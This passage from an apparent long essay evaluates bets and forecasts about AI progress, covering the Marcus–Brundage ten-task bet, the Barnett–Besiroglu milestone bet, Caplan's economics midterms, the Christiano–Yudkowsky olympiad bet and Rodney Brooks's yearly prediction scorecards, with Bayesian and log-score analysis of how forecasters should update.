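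The evidence for **task 6**, bug-free code, is less direct. Zvi, in *AI #190*, says the amount of code written at Anthropic is growing exponentially, but volume doesn't show that code is free of bugs. He also mentions a group that used ChatGPT to break into Google's Chrome browser through a chain of flaws. If AI can find serious flaws in software as widely tested as Chrome, then 10,000 lines that pass ordinary tests may still contain bugs, and judges can use the same tools to look for them. The code is also harder to check than a Lean proof, because a non-expert's everyday description of an app is less exact than a mathematician's statement of what a proof must establish.

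**Tasks 3 and 5**, obituaries and legal briefs, each combine a measurable requirement with a literary one. A clerk or a program can check whether a cited case exists, which suggests that a modestly tailored system could avoid inventing cases. Lawyers would have to judge whether the brief is persuasive. A blind comparison with briefs by practising lawyers would help, as would mixing AI obituaries with ones from the *New York Times*, but the terms don't require either.

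**Tasks 1 and 2**, on films and novels, are harder to measure than they look. The system isn't allowed to read reviews, so the panel needs works released after the system's training data ended. It also needs questions whose answers ordinary viewers and readers agree on. The Metaculus page showed a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, but that deadline is two years later than the bet's.

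The difficulty in all these everyday tasks is consistency. In November 2026 Google launched a benchmark of 544 simple questions, such as naming the colour of particular letters in a neon sign, to test whether models get easy things right every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* explains that most benchmarks measure the most difficult work a model can do, and reports significant progress on the new questions over the previous six months. A leading developer's decision to create such a test supports Marcus's complaint about reliability, but the progress suggests that the problem is shrinking.

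Judging tasks 7 and 8, the books and screenplays, depends almost entirely on taste. "Pulitzer-caliber" can't mean winning a Pulitzer, since most good books don't, and a prize jury might reject an AI's book on principle. In October 2026, Zvi's weekly summary of AI news still included the comment "Writing still needs work", which is only one reader's opinion but gives Marcus some support. Two panels of sensible judges could easily disagree about the same novel, which matters because Brundage needs at least one of tasks 7, 8 and 9 to win.

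### Marcus's count of zero

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". In his first reaction to Astra's release, he again wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the tasks as far as he knew, and added that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on them. Participants quote this reaction in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread begun by gleem.

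In the same reaction, Marcus also called Astra impressive and, on the available reports, a genuine advance, though he labelled his comments very tentative. He wanted to know how robust its abilities were, and he expected it to do best where software can verify the answers and to struggle with open-ended problems. Before the release, he had written that he would be surprised if Astra scored even five out of ten on the Brundage tasks. That is close to a usable forecast, but "surprised" could mean a 5% chance or a 30% chance.

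Marcus did not go through the tasks one by one in either September post. He also reached zero by counting tasks that AI had already succeeded at, whereas the judges must decide which tasks are feasible at modest cost. His count treats a task that nobody has properly tried as a failure, but the judges could still find it feasible. By the bet's standard, zero was probably too low by September, given Astra's results on unfamiliar games, and it is harder to defend after the Riemann proof.

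The evidence against his count comes mainly from people writing about games and mathematics rather than the bet. Some readers object to the tasks themselves. One participant in the Physics Forums thread thought most people would find the first four harder than Marcus expects, and pointed out that nobody uses such tasks to measure human intelligence. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether AI matches an average adult, but it doesn't help Brundage, who accepted the list.

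The published terms name no judges, and neither man appears to have announced a panel or conceded by the start of December 2026. Marcus's November post on the Riemann proof doesn't mention the bet. He argued there that the proof did not mean general AI had arrived, because a general AI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing feat that didn't carry over to much else.

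### Wrong in a way that others can check

Scott Alexander gave an unflattering account of Marcus's earlier record in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. A developer releases an impressive AI, Alexander wrote, and someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks require real intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find new ones. Yet Alexander called Marcus's 2020 post on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, "great". A reader can think Marcus was wrong about what larger models would do and still admire him for naming failures specific enough for anyone to test on the next model.

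Marcus sees his record differently, writing in 2024 that he had been predicting the limits of neural networks since 2001 and that nearly all of those predictions had held. The disagreement probably depends on what one counts. Individual errors he listed disappeared in later models, while the broader complaint that models make things up has lasted much longer. The Brundage bet fixes its ten tasks in advance, so neither side can choose examples afterwards.

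The bet can't settle the other half of his forecast, "not by this method", because it allows any kind of AI system to pass the tasks. For nearly a decade Marcus has argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and representations, in addition to neural networks. When reports suggested that Astra builds such models as it works, he called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He also attributed much of the success with the Riemann hypothesis to Lean, a symbolic tool. If a system of this kind passes eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will lose the bet but could still say he was right about the method. To make that claim testable too, he would have to specify in advance which systems count as the method he rejects.

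## Bets against fast AI progress that came due

The bet between Marcus and Brundage won't be settled until the end of 2027. In three earlier disputes about AI milestones, enough has already happened to show that the person who expected faster progress was closer.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They would bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. They offered the same bet for 1 January 2030 at 3 to 1 in their own favour. The table lists the milestones with Barnett's comments on them from March 2023.

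| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion from cloud providers | Computing was doubling every six months, fast enough to get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
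| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that loads and empties a dishwasher reliably at close to human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Too low a bar, since most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

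Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the second bet. This was consistent with offering it, because at those odds he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Critics objected that the offer didn't contradict the post. Someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no obvious reason to take the 2030 bet, which required 75% confidence that at least two milestones would occur. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of general AI, so anyone who thought general AI might be close should consider them much more likely. The post's author disagreed about some of them. He thought an AI could become dangerous by writing software while cars and robots still struggled with vision and control, and only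 the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely to him in that future.

Barnett's confidence fell in stages. After a Google model made a breakthrough on MATH, he downloaded the dataset and looked through the problems. Many were simple, and an ordinary mathematics program could have solved some of them. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. He now put his chance of winning at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. But he concluded that MATH was easier than he had thought, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He therefore made his median date for general AI only a few years earlier.

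That can sound like an excuse, but anyone could check it by opening the dataset. One respondent, confident of winning, proposed a second bet on something closer to what Barnett had thought MATH measured. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset and had been too careless the first time. The proposal was a fair test, since a sceptic whose wider view is unchanged after a milestone proves easier than it looked should be able to name a harder one.

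Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both paid, and one winner took the money but kept the option of returning it if the milestones unexpectedly were not reached.

Matthew and Tamay conceded the bet early, so nobody had to rule on whether the milestones had been met. The olympiad milestone was met in July 2025. About three years after the offer, a reader counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met and the two physical ones as still unmet, but gave no dates or scores. A strict judge might have hesitated to count some of the milestones as met, because the terms excluded any system that had seen test questions in training, and outsiders can rarely rule that out. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still gave the two men an 8% chance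 of winning under the original wording.

In a comment on Manifold, Barnett said he lost because his timelines were too long and because he had not noticed that existing trends would take AI past his chosen milestones unless progress slowed sharply. Even someone with accurate timelines can lose by setting a threshold that an existing trend is about to cross. An hour spent plotting past scores would have revealed the problem. Barnett may also have overcorrected, since he dismissed the Tesla milestone as too easy, yet it was one of the two that the reader counted as still unmet.

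### Caplan's midterms

By the time he conceded, Barnett had already taken the faster side of another bet, this one with the economist Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan was unimpressed by predictions that it would soon do much better. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He had a good betting record, and The Guardian headlined a 2023 article about him *This economist won every bet he made on the future*.

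Caplan and Barnett agreed in January 2023 that, by 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Because Caplan is grading exams that decide his own bet, Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an earlier one.

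Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have placed fourth in the class. It got two of the six true-or-false questions wrong, including one on whether licensing mechanics raises their wages. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

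Those expectations in effect gave Caplan an 89% chance of winning. If each of six exams is a coin toss between an A and a B, the AI's chance of getting at least five As is 7/64, or 11%. After seeing the result, Caplan put his chance of winning at 10–15%, which he attributed to luck. An AI needs roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam to win the bet 85–90% of the time.

Caplan at first suspected that his published answers were in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that they weren't, but he checked by giving it an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams to learn from. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. Some readers complained that he had taken off marks for disagreeing with his politics. If he did, the A is more convincing, because the bias lowered GPT-4's score. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's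 midterm and gets an A*, had also graded the first exam himself and given it the same grade, though he wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could get an A on five exams out of six.

"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. A reader had warned him in January that anyone who always predicts failure will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters. Someone who wins 95% of bets at even odds will still do very well, so the warning doesn't rule out the strategy for betting. The weakness was Caplan's choice of base rate. He used the record of new technologies in general, which left out everything specific to this one, including that a chatbot not built to study economics had just scraped a D.

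Caplan did not concede in March 2023, partly because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The bet is formally open until 2029, and in July 2025 a Manifold market put his chance of winning at 7%.

Caplan hasn't given up his wider scepticism. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he bets Barnett that gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, won't exceed its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. AI could pass an economics exam without transforming the economy, so Caplan can lose the exam bet and win this one without contradicting himself.

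### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students. In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal there by 2025. This was one of the few questions they could find on which their views of AI progress differed. They bet their reputations rather than money, and in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%.

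In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both systems got 35 points out of 42 by solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. A year earlier, Google's systems had reached silver standard, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and Willison adds that some solutions took up to three days.

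Before the contest, Christiano prepared for disputes by posting the rules he would use to judge Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to exist before the contest and finish within the time limit, and its developers could not run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. According to a later comment on Christiano's post, the market resolved as "yes" with his confirmation.

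The table gives the log scores, along with two other forecasts from early 2022.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Log score, gold won | Log score, had it not been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | −2.53 | −0.08 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | −1.83 | −0.17 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30% | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Manifold, after an early trade | 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 |

Yudkowsky finished 0.69 ahead, the natural logarithm of 2, because he had given the outcome twice Christiano's probability. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have led by only 0.09. Christiano had worked out the same stakes beforehand in bits, with one for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold and an eighth for himself if none did. Both men scored poorly because they had thought gold unlikely, and a reader who gave it 30% on little more than a hunch scored better than either.

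People closer to the technology had also underestimated its progress. According to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, predicted in 2021 that AI would score only 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Christiano had competed in the IMO himself, and he blamed part of his error on people's tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for others. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. He also said on Manifold that public progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so misjudging the problems explained only part of his error.

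His more detailed view held up better. He gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, and both gold-medal systems failed the sixth. He had also warned that gold might depend on a year with convenient problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly reports that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved, so the contest had little chance of revealing new abilities.

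### Bets the slower side has won

Sceptics sometimes win these bets. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. A computer beat him in 1989, so he would have lost the same bet without a deadline.

A more recent bet on the same olympiad was Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a small play-money market on whether the public would have access to a system capable of gold. It resolved as "no" nine days after the period set aside for the contest, because the models that won gold were experimental and their developers had not released them. Those who bet on slower progress therefore won even though AI was capable of gold. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 to a similar condition in the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, which required developers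 to publish their system before the contest.

Other bets have been settled in favor of the side that expected faster progress. In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter $100 that within three years AI would learn to combine the elements of a picture as instructed. He claims victory in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast.

The record so far is biased towards people who bet on fast progress. They can win as soon as AI reaches a milestone, or earlier if the opponent concedes as Barnett did, while sceptics usually have to wait for the deadline. Halfway through a batch of ten-year bets, every bet settled by events will be a loss for the sceptics, even if they go on to win most of the rest. Sceptics also miss out on easy wins when nobody accepts their offers, as Marcus probably did when Musk didn't take up his 2024 bet.

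### How far a lost bet should move a belief

After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused, and the arithmetic supports him. Let *H* be a claim about general AI and *E* the milestone. By Bayes' rule,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*) ≤ P(*H*) / P(*E*),

because P(*E* | *H*) cannot be more than 1. If a sceptic thought a milestone had a 50% chance, seeing it fall can at most double the probability of any claim. Someone who gave the reader's claim 5% could go no higher than 10%.

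Even that much is justified only if the milestone was certain to occur if the claim was true. Suppose a sceptic gives general AI a 20% chance of ever arriving and a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by its deadline. If the milestone would have a 70% chance given that general AI is coming, losing a bet against it should raise the 20% to 28%. If the milestone was equally likely either way, as Barnett came to think was the case for many MATH problems, the 20% shouldn't change.

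Christiano had said in advance that an AI winning IMO gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He gave gold an 8% chance, which implies he thought it had about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and 6% if it wasn't. To be consistent, he should have planned to lower his 25% to about 24% if no AI won gold. He regarded a gold as significant evidence but a poor proxy for whether transformative AI was coming, because he thought an AI probably wouldn't win one by 2025 even if it was.

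The limit from Bayes' rule also assumes that the sceptic's probability for the milestone was reasonable. If a sceptic gave the milestone an 8% chance, or expected to win the bet 89% of the time, and then lost, that is a reason to doubt the method that produced the number and other forecasts made the same way. Christiano acknowledged this when he wrote that a gold medal would suggest his error bars were too narrow.

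However, several lost bets are weaker evidence than they appear if the losses come from the same development. An IMO gold was on Barnett and Besiroglu's list, decided the Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute and was the subject of another bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Caplan's exams, MATH and the olympiad all consist of short written problems with agreed answers. A sceptic who fully revised their forecast after each loss would be counting language models' success on such problems several times.

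Over about two years, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from around 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047. The bet was not the main reason for the second change. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, he cited his experience with ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, larger training budgets and the chance that AI would speed up AI research. He had also cut his estimate of how long regulation would delay AI from 20 years to between three and ten.

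## Rodney Brooks's yearly scorecard, 2018 to 2026

Barnett and Caplan each had an opponent who stood to gain by checking the result. Rodney Brooks has kept a longer record, but he has no opponent and judges it himself. Brooks is a roboticist who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018, he published three tables of dated predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He complained that pundits made wild claims about AI with "no responsibility for being right or wrong", and he promised to review his own claims every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

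### What the dates mean

Brooks dates his predictions with three labels. "NET 2030", for "no earlier than", means the event will not happen before 2030. "BY 2030" means it will happen by the end of 2030, and a prediction with both labels gives a window. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, however long Brooks lives.

NIML replaces "never" with the claim that an event won't happen before 1 January 2050. Brooks is wrong if it happens sooner. The label doesn't cover later years, so someone who expects the event in 2060 and someone who thinks it impossible could both use it.

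Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had progressed. He considered a technology a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, and thought it might arrive fairly soon if versions were already in wide use and people wanted it. He knew these rules could still make him too optimistic. They would have led him to expect everyone to be using IPv6, a 1996 replacement for the internet's addressing system, by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried only about 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the category. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks later blamed many bad forecasts on people who switch between the different speeds at which technologies develop and spread.

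The table gives his main AI and robotics predictions in shortened form, with their status after his latest revision, in July 2026.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Marked accurate |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognizable patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | "Too optimistic" |
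| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and NET 2035 | No lab demo yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Marked accurate early |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | Marked accurate early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
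| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of the existence of humans as a six-year-old understands them | NIML | Open |

The last row is the closest Brooks came to a dated prediction about general AI. Below the table he wrote, without giving a date, that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things people can do, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He also wrote that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence, and admitted that he had made the figure up.

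The robot row would have trouble passing the clairvoyance test, because nobody has agreed what behaviour would show that a robot has "any real idea" that it exists. The part about six-year-olds is easier to check, because a judge could ask a robot and a group of children the same questions about what other people know and want. The row covers only robots, so a language model could match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, which would meet most definitions of general AI, without affecting this prediction.

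### Green, red and blue

Each January Brooks copies out the tables and adds dated comments beside the 2018 text. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) explains that he marks accurate predictions green, those that were too pessimistic red and those that were too optimistic blue. A paler blue marks NET ("no earlier than") predictions that were right although the event still hadn't happened years later. By January 2023 he had 14 greens and one red. The Los Angeles Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*, called most of his predictions "spot-on".

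The fixed text and yearly review are strengths because anyone can compare a mark with the words it applies to, and the dated comments preserve opinions that Brooks later dropped. In January 2023, he thought electric cars might reach 30% of US car sales as early as 2026, which would have made his NET 2027 prediction wrong. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

The later tables seem to contain one copying error. They give NET 2021 for the first driverless taxi service in a major US city, while the original post gives NET 2022. This doesn't affect the result, because Brooks marked the prediction correct in January 2022, when both dates had arrived.

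The green marks are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. A NET prediction is correct if the event happens after the date or never happens, so most of them turn out correct simply because progress is slow. A commenter called rexreed made this objection in *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a Hacker News discussion of Brooks's record. A prediction that flying cars would be in widespread use no earlier than 2025, for example, would still be right if they arrived in 2060.

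Another commenter, Denzel, rightly replied that Brooks was answering executives who had promised much earlier dates. Brooks reprints 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that were current in 2017. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of them had passed, and none had come true. Suppose an executive gave a service an 80% chance of arriving by some date and Brooks gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the executive's log score is −1.61 and Brooks's is −0.11. A NET prediction can therefore be informative, but only when someone credible expects the event sooner.

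Labeling a date "no earlier than" (NET) also hides excessive optimism, because late arrival can't make the prediction false. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) calls his dates for people on Mars, NET 2032 and NET 2036, wildly optimistic, yet expects to check them off as "not wrong". He also says his dates for home robots, NET 2030 and NET 2035, are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated one, so he evidently thinks of them as rough estimates of when the robots will arrive. If so, a median date, with an even chance of arrival on either side, would have been more informative, and late arrival would have counted against it.

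### What he missed, and what he says about language models

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. In 2018 he almost made a wrong prediction about when Bitcoin's price would fall from more than $12,000 to $200, but he left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. His biggest surprise was SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years. He usually doubts that kind of fast deployment, but he had made no prediction about the rocket, so it did not affect his score.

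Brooks says "No and yes" when addressing whether he saw language models coming. He had predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. Language models won general attention in 2023, and the key paper behind them dates from 2017. But he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Brooks (2025) called it a surprise that language models work as well as they do, and said that nobody really understands why.

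A Hacker News commenter, sashank_1509, called the "next big thing" prediction clearly false, because language models are deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks himself says developers built them on the same sort of networks with many more layers, which supports the objection. But in January 2018, when a commenter he addressed as Yann objected that the general method of deep learning would not go away, Brooks replied that he expected only the hype around it to burst, and a new "poster child" for AI to take its place. His green mark is fair by that explanation but wrong by the wording of the row, and the table doesn't include the explanation.

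He was stricter with himself about the conversational agent. In January 2024 he considered half of that prediction fulfilled, because ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation without falling into recognizable patterns. He thought it still lacked long-term context, since it had no memory it could update beyond the text of the current exchange. In January 2026 he wrote "I was too optimistic", and said that language models would need some form of episodic memory and probably continuous updating. A more lenient judge might have accepted a chatbot that saves notes from earlier conversations. The deployment entry is also ambiguous, because it gives the date only as "2025", with neither NET nor BY, and Brooks chose the reading that made his prediction wrong.

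A forecast Brooks made outside the tables has held up less well. In January 2023, as Slashdot quotes him, he said that large language models "may find a niche" but were not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and that their novelty would wear off. The claim about general intelligence is still open. "Niche" already looks wrong, since Brooks accepts that language models became the next big thing in AI that year. In January 2026 he also reported real progress in AI coding assistants, though he called their use narrow.

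### When is a taxi driverless?

Brooks's most disputed prediction was that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like would arrive in a major US city no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He didn't accept that he had been too pessimistic, because remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like the predicted event but differ from what companies had promised.

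Brooks defended the category in July 2026. He argued that companies had promised cars that drive themselves, but Waymo depends on customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave his argument some support. Waymo's cars reached so many dark traffic lights that their requests for human confirmation backed up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

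In the Hacker News discussion, coderintherye accused Brooks of moving the goalposts, and gwern called his criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty". Animats doubted the reports, repeated by Brooks, that remote staff intervened every mile or two, reasoning that passengers would notice the waits. But mvdtnz thought a car that people sometimes operate isn't self-driving by any sensible definition.

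Brooks stated his condition before Waymo succeeded. In January 2019 he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". But it isn't clear that Waymo's staff operate the cars in this sense. Brooks says they don't control the steering or brakes but advise the cars, for example to go around a parked truck.

Brooks had a better defence in his original post, which said his milestones meant viable, sustainable businesses, not demonstrations. According to one Hacker News commenter, Waymo had published no official figures showing whether its rides make money. Brooks also reports that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house, so a strict judge could rule that the service doesn't offer arbitrary destinations.

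In July 2026 he relaxed the criterion for another prediction, that such services would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He now counts services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. His prediction is easier to refute now that more services count. The prediction is still very likely to hold, because Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 before 2028.

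The concession therefore barely affected his scorecard. If he had made it for the NET 2032 prediction too, he would have lost his main reason for not counting Waymo and might have had to mark himself too pessimistic. Brooks appears to treat that prediction as closed. He says six dated predictions about cars remain, which is correct only if this one is left out. An outside judge would probably have insisted on one definition of "driverless" for both rows. Another commenter, qznc, advised him to put his predictions on a third-party platform.

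### Seven marks before their dates

The July revision, which Brooks published on the 26th, also replaced his long tables with short ones and marked seven predictions before their dates.

| Prediction | Date | Early mark | Brooks's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Accurate | Waymo can't grow fivefold in 2027 |
| A major city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | Accurate | No city has considered it, except perhaps Singapore |
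| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Accurate | Sales are far too low |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | Accurate | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| Deployed robots that carry packages inside the front door | NET 2028 | Accurate | No plausible demonstration |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Too optimistic | Both companies have paused flights |
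| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | Accurate | Too few flights, and none to the space station in 2026 |

These are safe calls, but a NET 2028 prediction isn't settled until the end of 2027, 17 months after the post. If each of the six "accurate" marks independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is an 11% chance that at least one is wrong. Brooks could have written "98% likely" beside each and waited. He does promise to mention each prediction when its date comes up, and he could reverse a mark then.

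Choosing when to score a prediction after seeing how events are going can bias a record, as it can with censored forecasts. Brooks marked one of the seven against himself, so the bias here is probably small. That mark also shows why a second reader would help, because Brooks contradicts himself about it. He says at the start of the spaceflight section that unexpected events guarantee both of its early-marked predictions were correct, then concedes a few paragraphs later that the suborbital one was too optimistic.

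Brooks's July tables give only the predictions and their dates, which makes the predictions harder to check. In January he had planned to collect eight years of comments in an archival post, but readers who want his 2018 explanations, some of which define the events, still have to go back to the older posts. By his count, 19 predictions remain open, five of them marked NIML.

### Two rows as probabilities

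Brooks gave no probabilities, so scoring his predictions requires assumptions. The scores in the table assume that "NET 2032" for the taxi service meant a 10% chance of arrival before 2032, and that "2025" for the conversational agent meant a 70% chance of deployment by the end of that year. Each prediction is scored under a strict judge and a lenient one.

| Prediction | Judge's ruling | Brier score | Log score |
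|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service before 2032, 10% | Strict: Waymo doesn't count, and nothing else arrives in time | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Taxi service before 2032, 10% | Lenient: Waymo counts | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| Conversational agent by end of 2025, 70% | Strict: no system has long-term context | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Conversational agent by end of 2025, 70% | Lenient: saved notes count | 0.09 | −0.36 |

Brooks judged both predictions strictly, although strictness improves his score on taxis and lowers it on conversation. This suggests that he doesn't simply choose whichever interpretation improves his score. His log scores for the two predictions total −1.31 under strict judging and −2.66 under lenient judging, so strictness still helps him overall. The strict score for taxis is provisional until the end of 2031.

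Probabilities would also make the count of greens and reds easier to interpret. Leaving aside the blue marks, 14 greens and one red would be about what one expects from someone who was 93% sure of each prediction, but even one red would be surprising from someone who was 99.9% sure.

### Five predictions to 2036

In spring 2025 Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, added five forecasts that run to 1 January 2036:

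- **Quantum computers:** the successful ones will directly imitate physical systems, mainly for work on materials and physics.
- **Self-driving cars:** Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether they succeed in the US, and the rate of human intervention will determine whether they are profitable.
- **Humanoid robots:** their dexterity in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and walking ones will remain unsafe near people without new types of mechanical systems.
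- **Neural computation:** researchers will find several promising alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- **Language models:** models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to good deployments, and companies will compete over mechanisms that keep models "boxed in".

Brooks says these forecasts concern whether things will happen in the decade, not when. Their shared end date is an improvement on NET, because a NET forecast can stay right indefinitely while nothing happens. But their wording is looser. The prediction about humanoid robots depends on what counts as "pathetic", and Brooks allows that dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word. He did anticipate a dispute over definitions this time, writing in 2025 that companies would put wheels on their robots and still call them humanoid.

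The forecast about language models is the hardest to score. Brooks doesn't say how many deployments must use explanations or safeguards, or how to tell whether explanations were the "key" to a good deployment. In his first review of the forecast, in January 2026, he cites Google's Gemini, which now links to sources, as an example of companies adding explanations. A link lets the user check a source, but that source may not be the data that led the model to its answer. Brooks excluded Waymo because its service fell short of what companies had promised, and an equally strict standard would exclude Gemini's links.

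He could still set the criteria, since almost all of the decade remains. One version might read, "There is an 80% probability that, on 1 January 2036, at least six of the ten most widely used language models will identify the training data behind an answer, in a form that an outside auditor has tested." That covers only the first half of his forecast, and he might well want a lower probability, but an outside judge could score it without asking him what he meant.

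## "Never" in crowd forecasts and expert surveys

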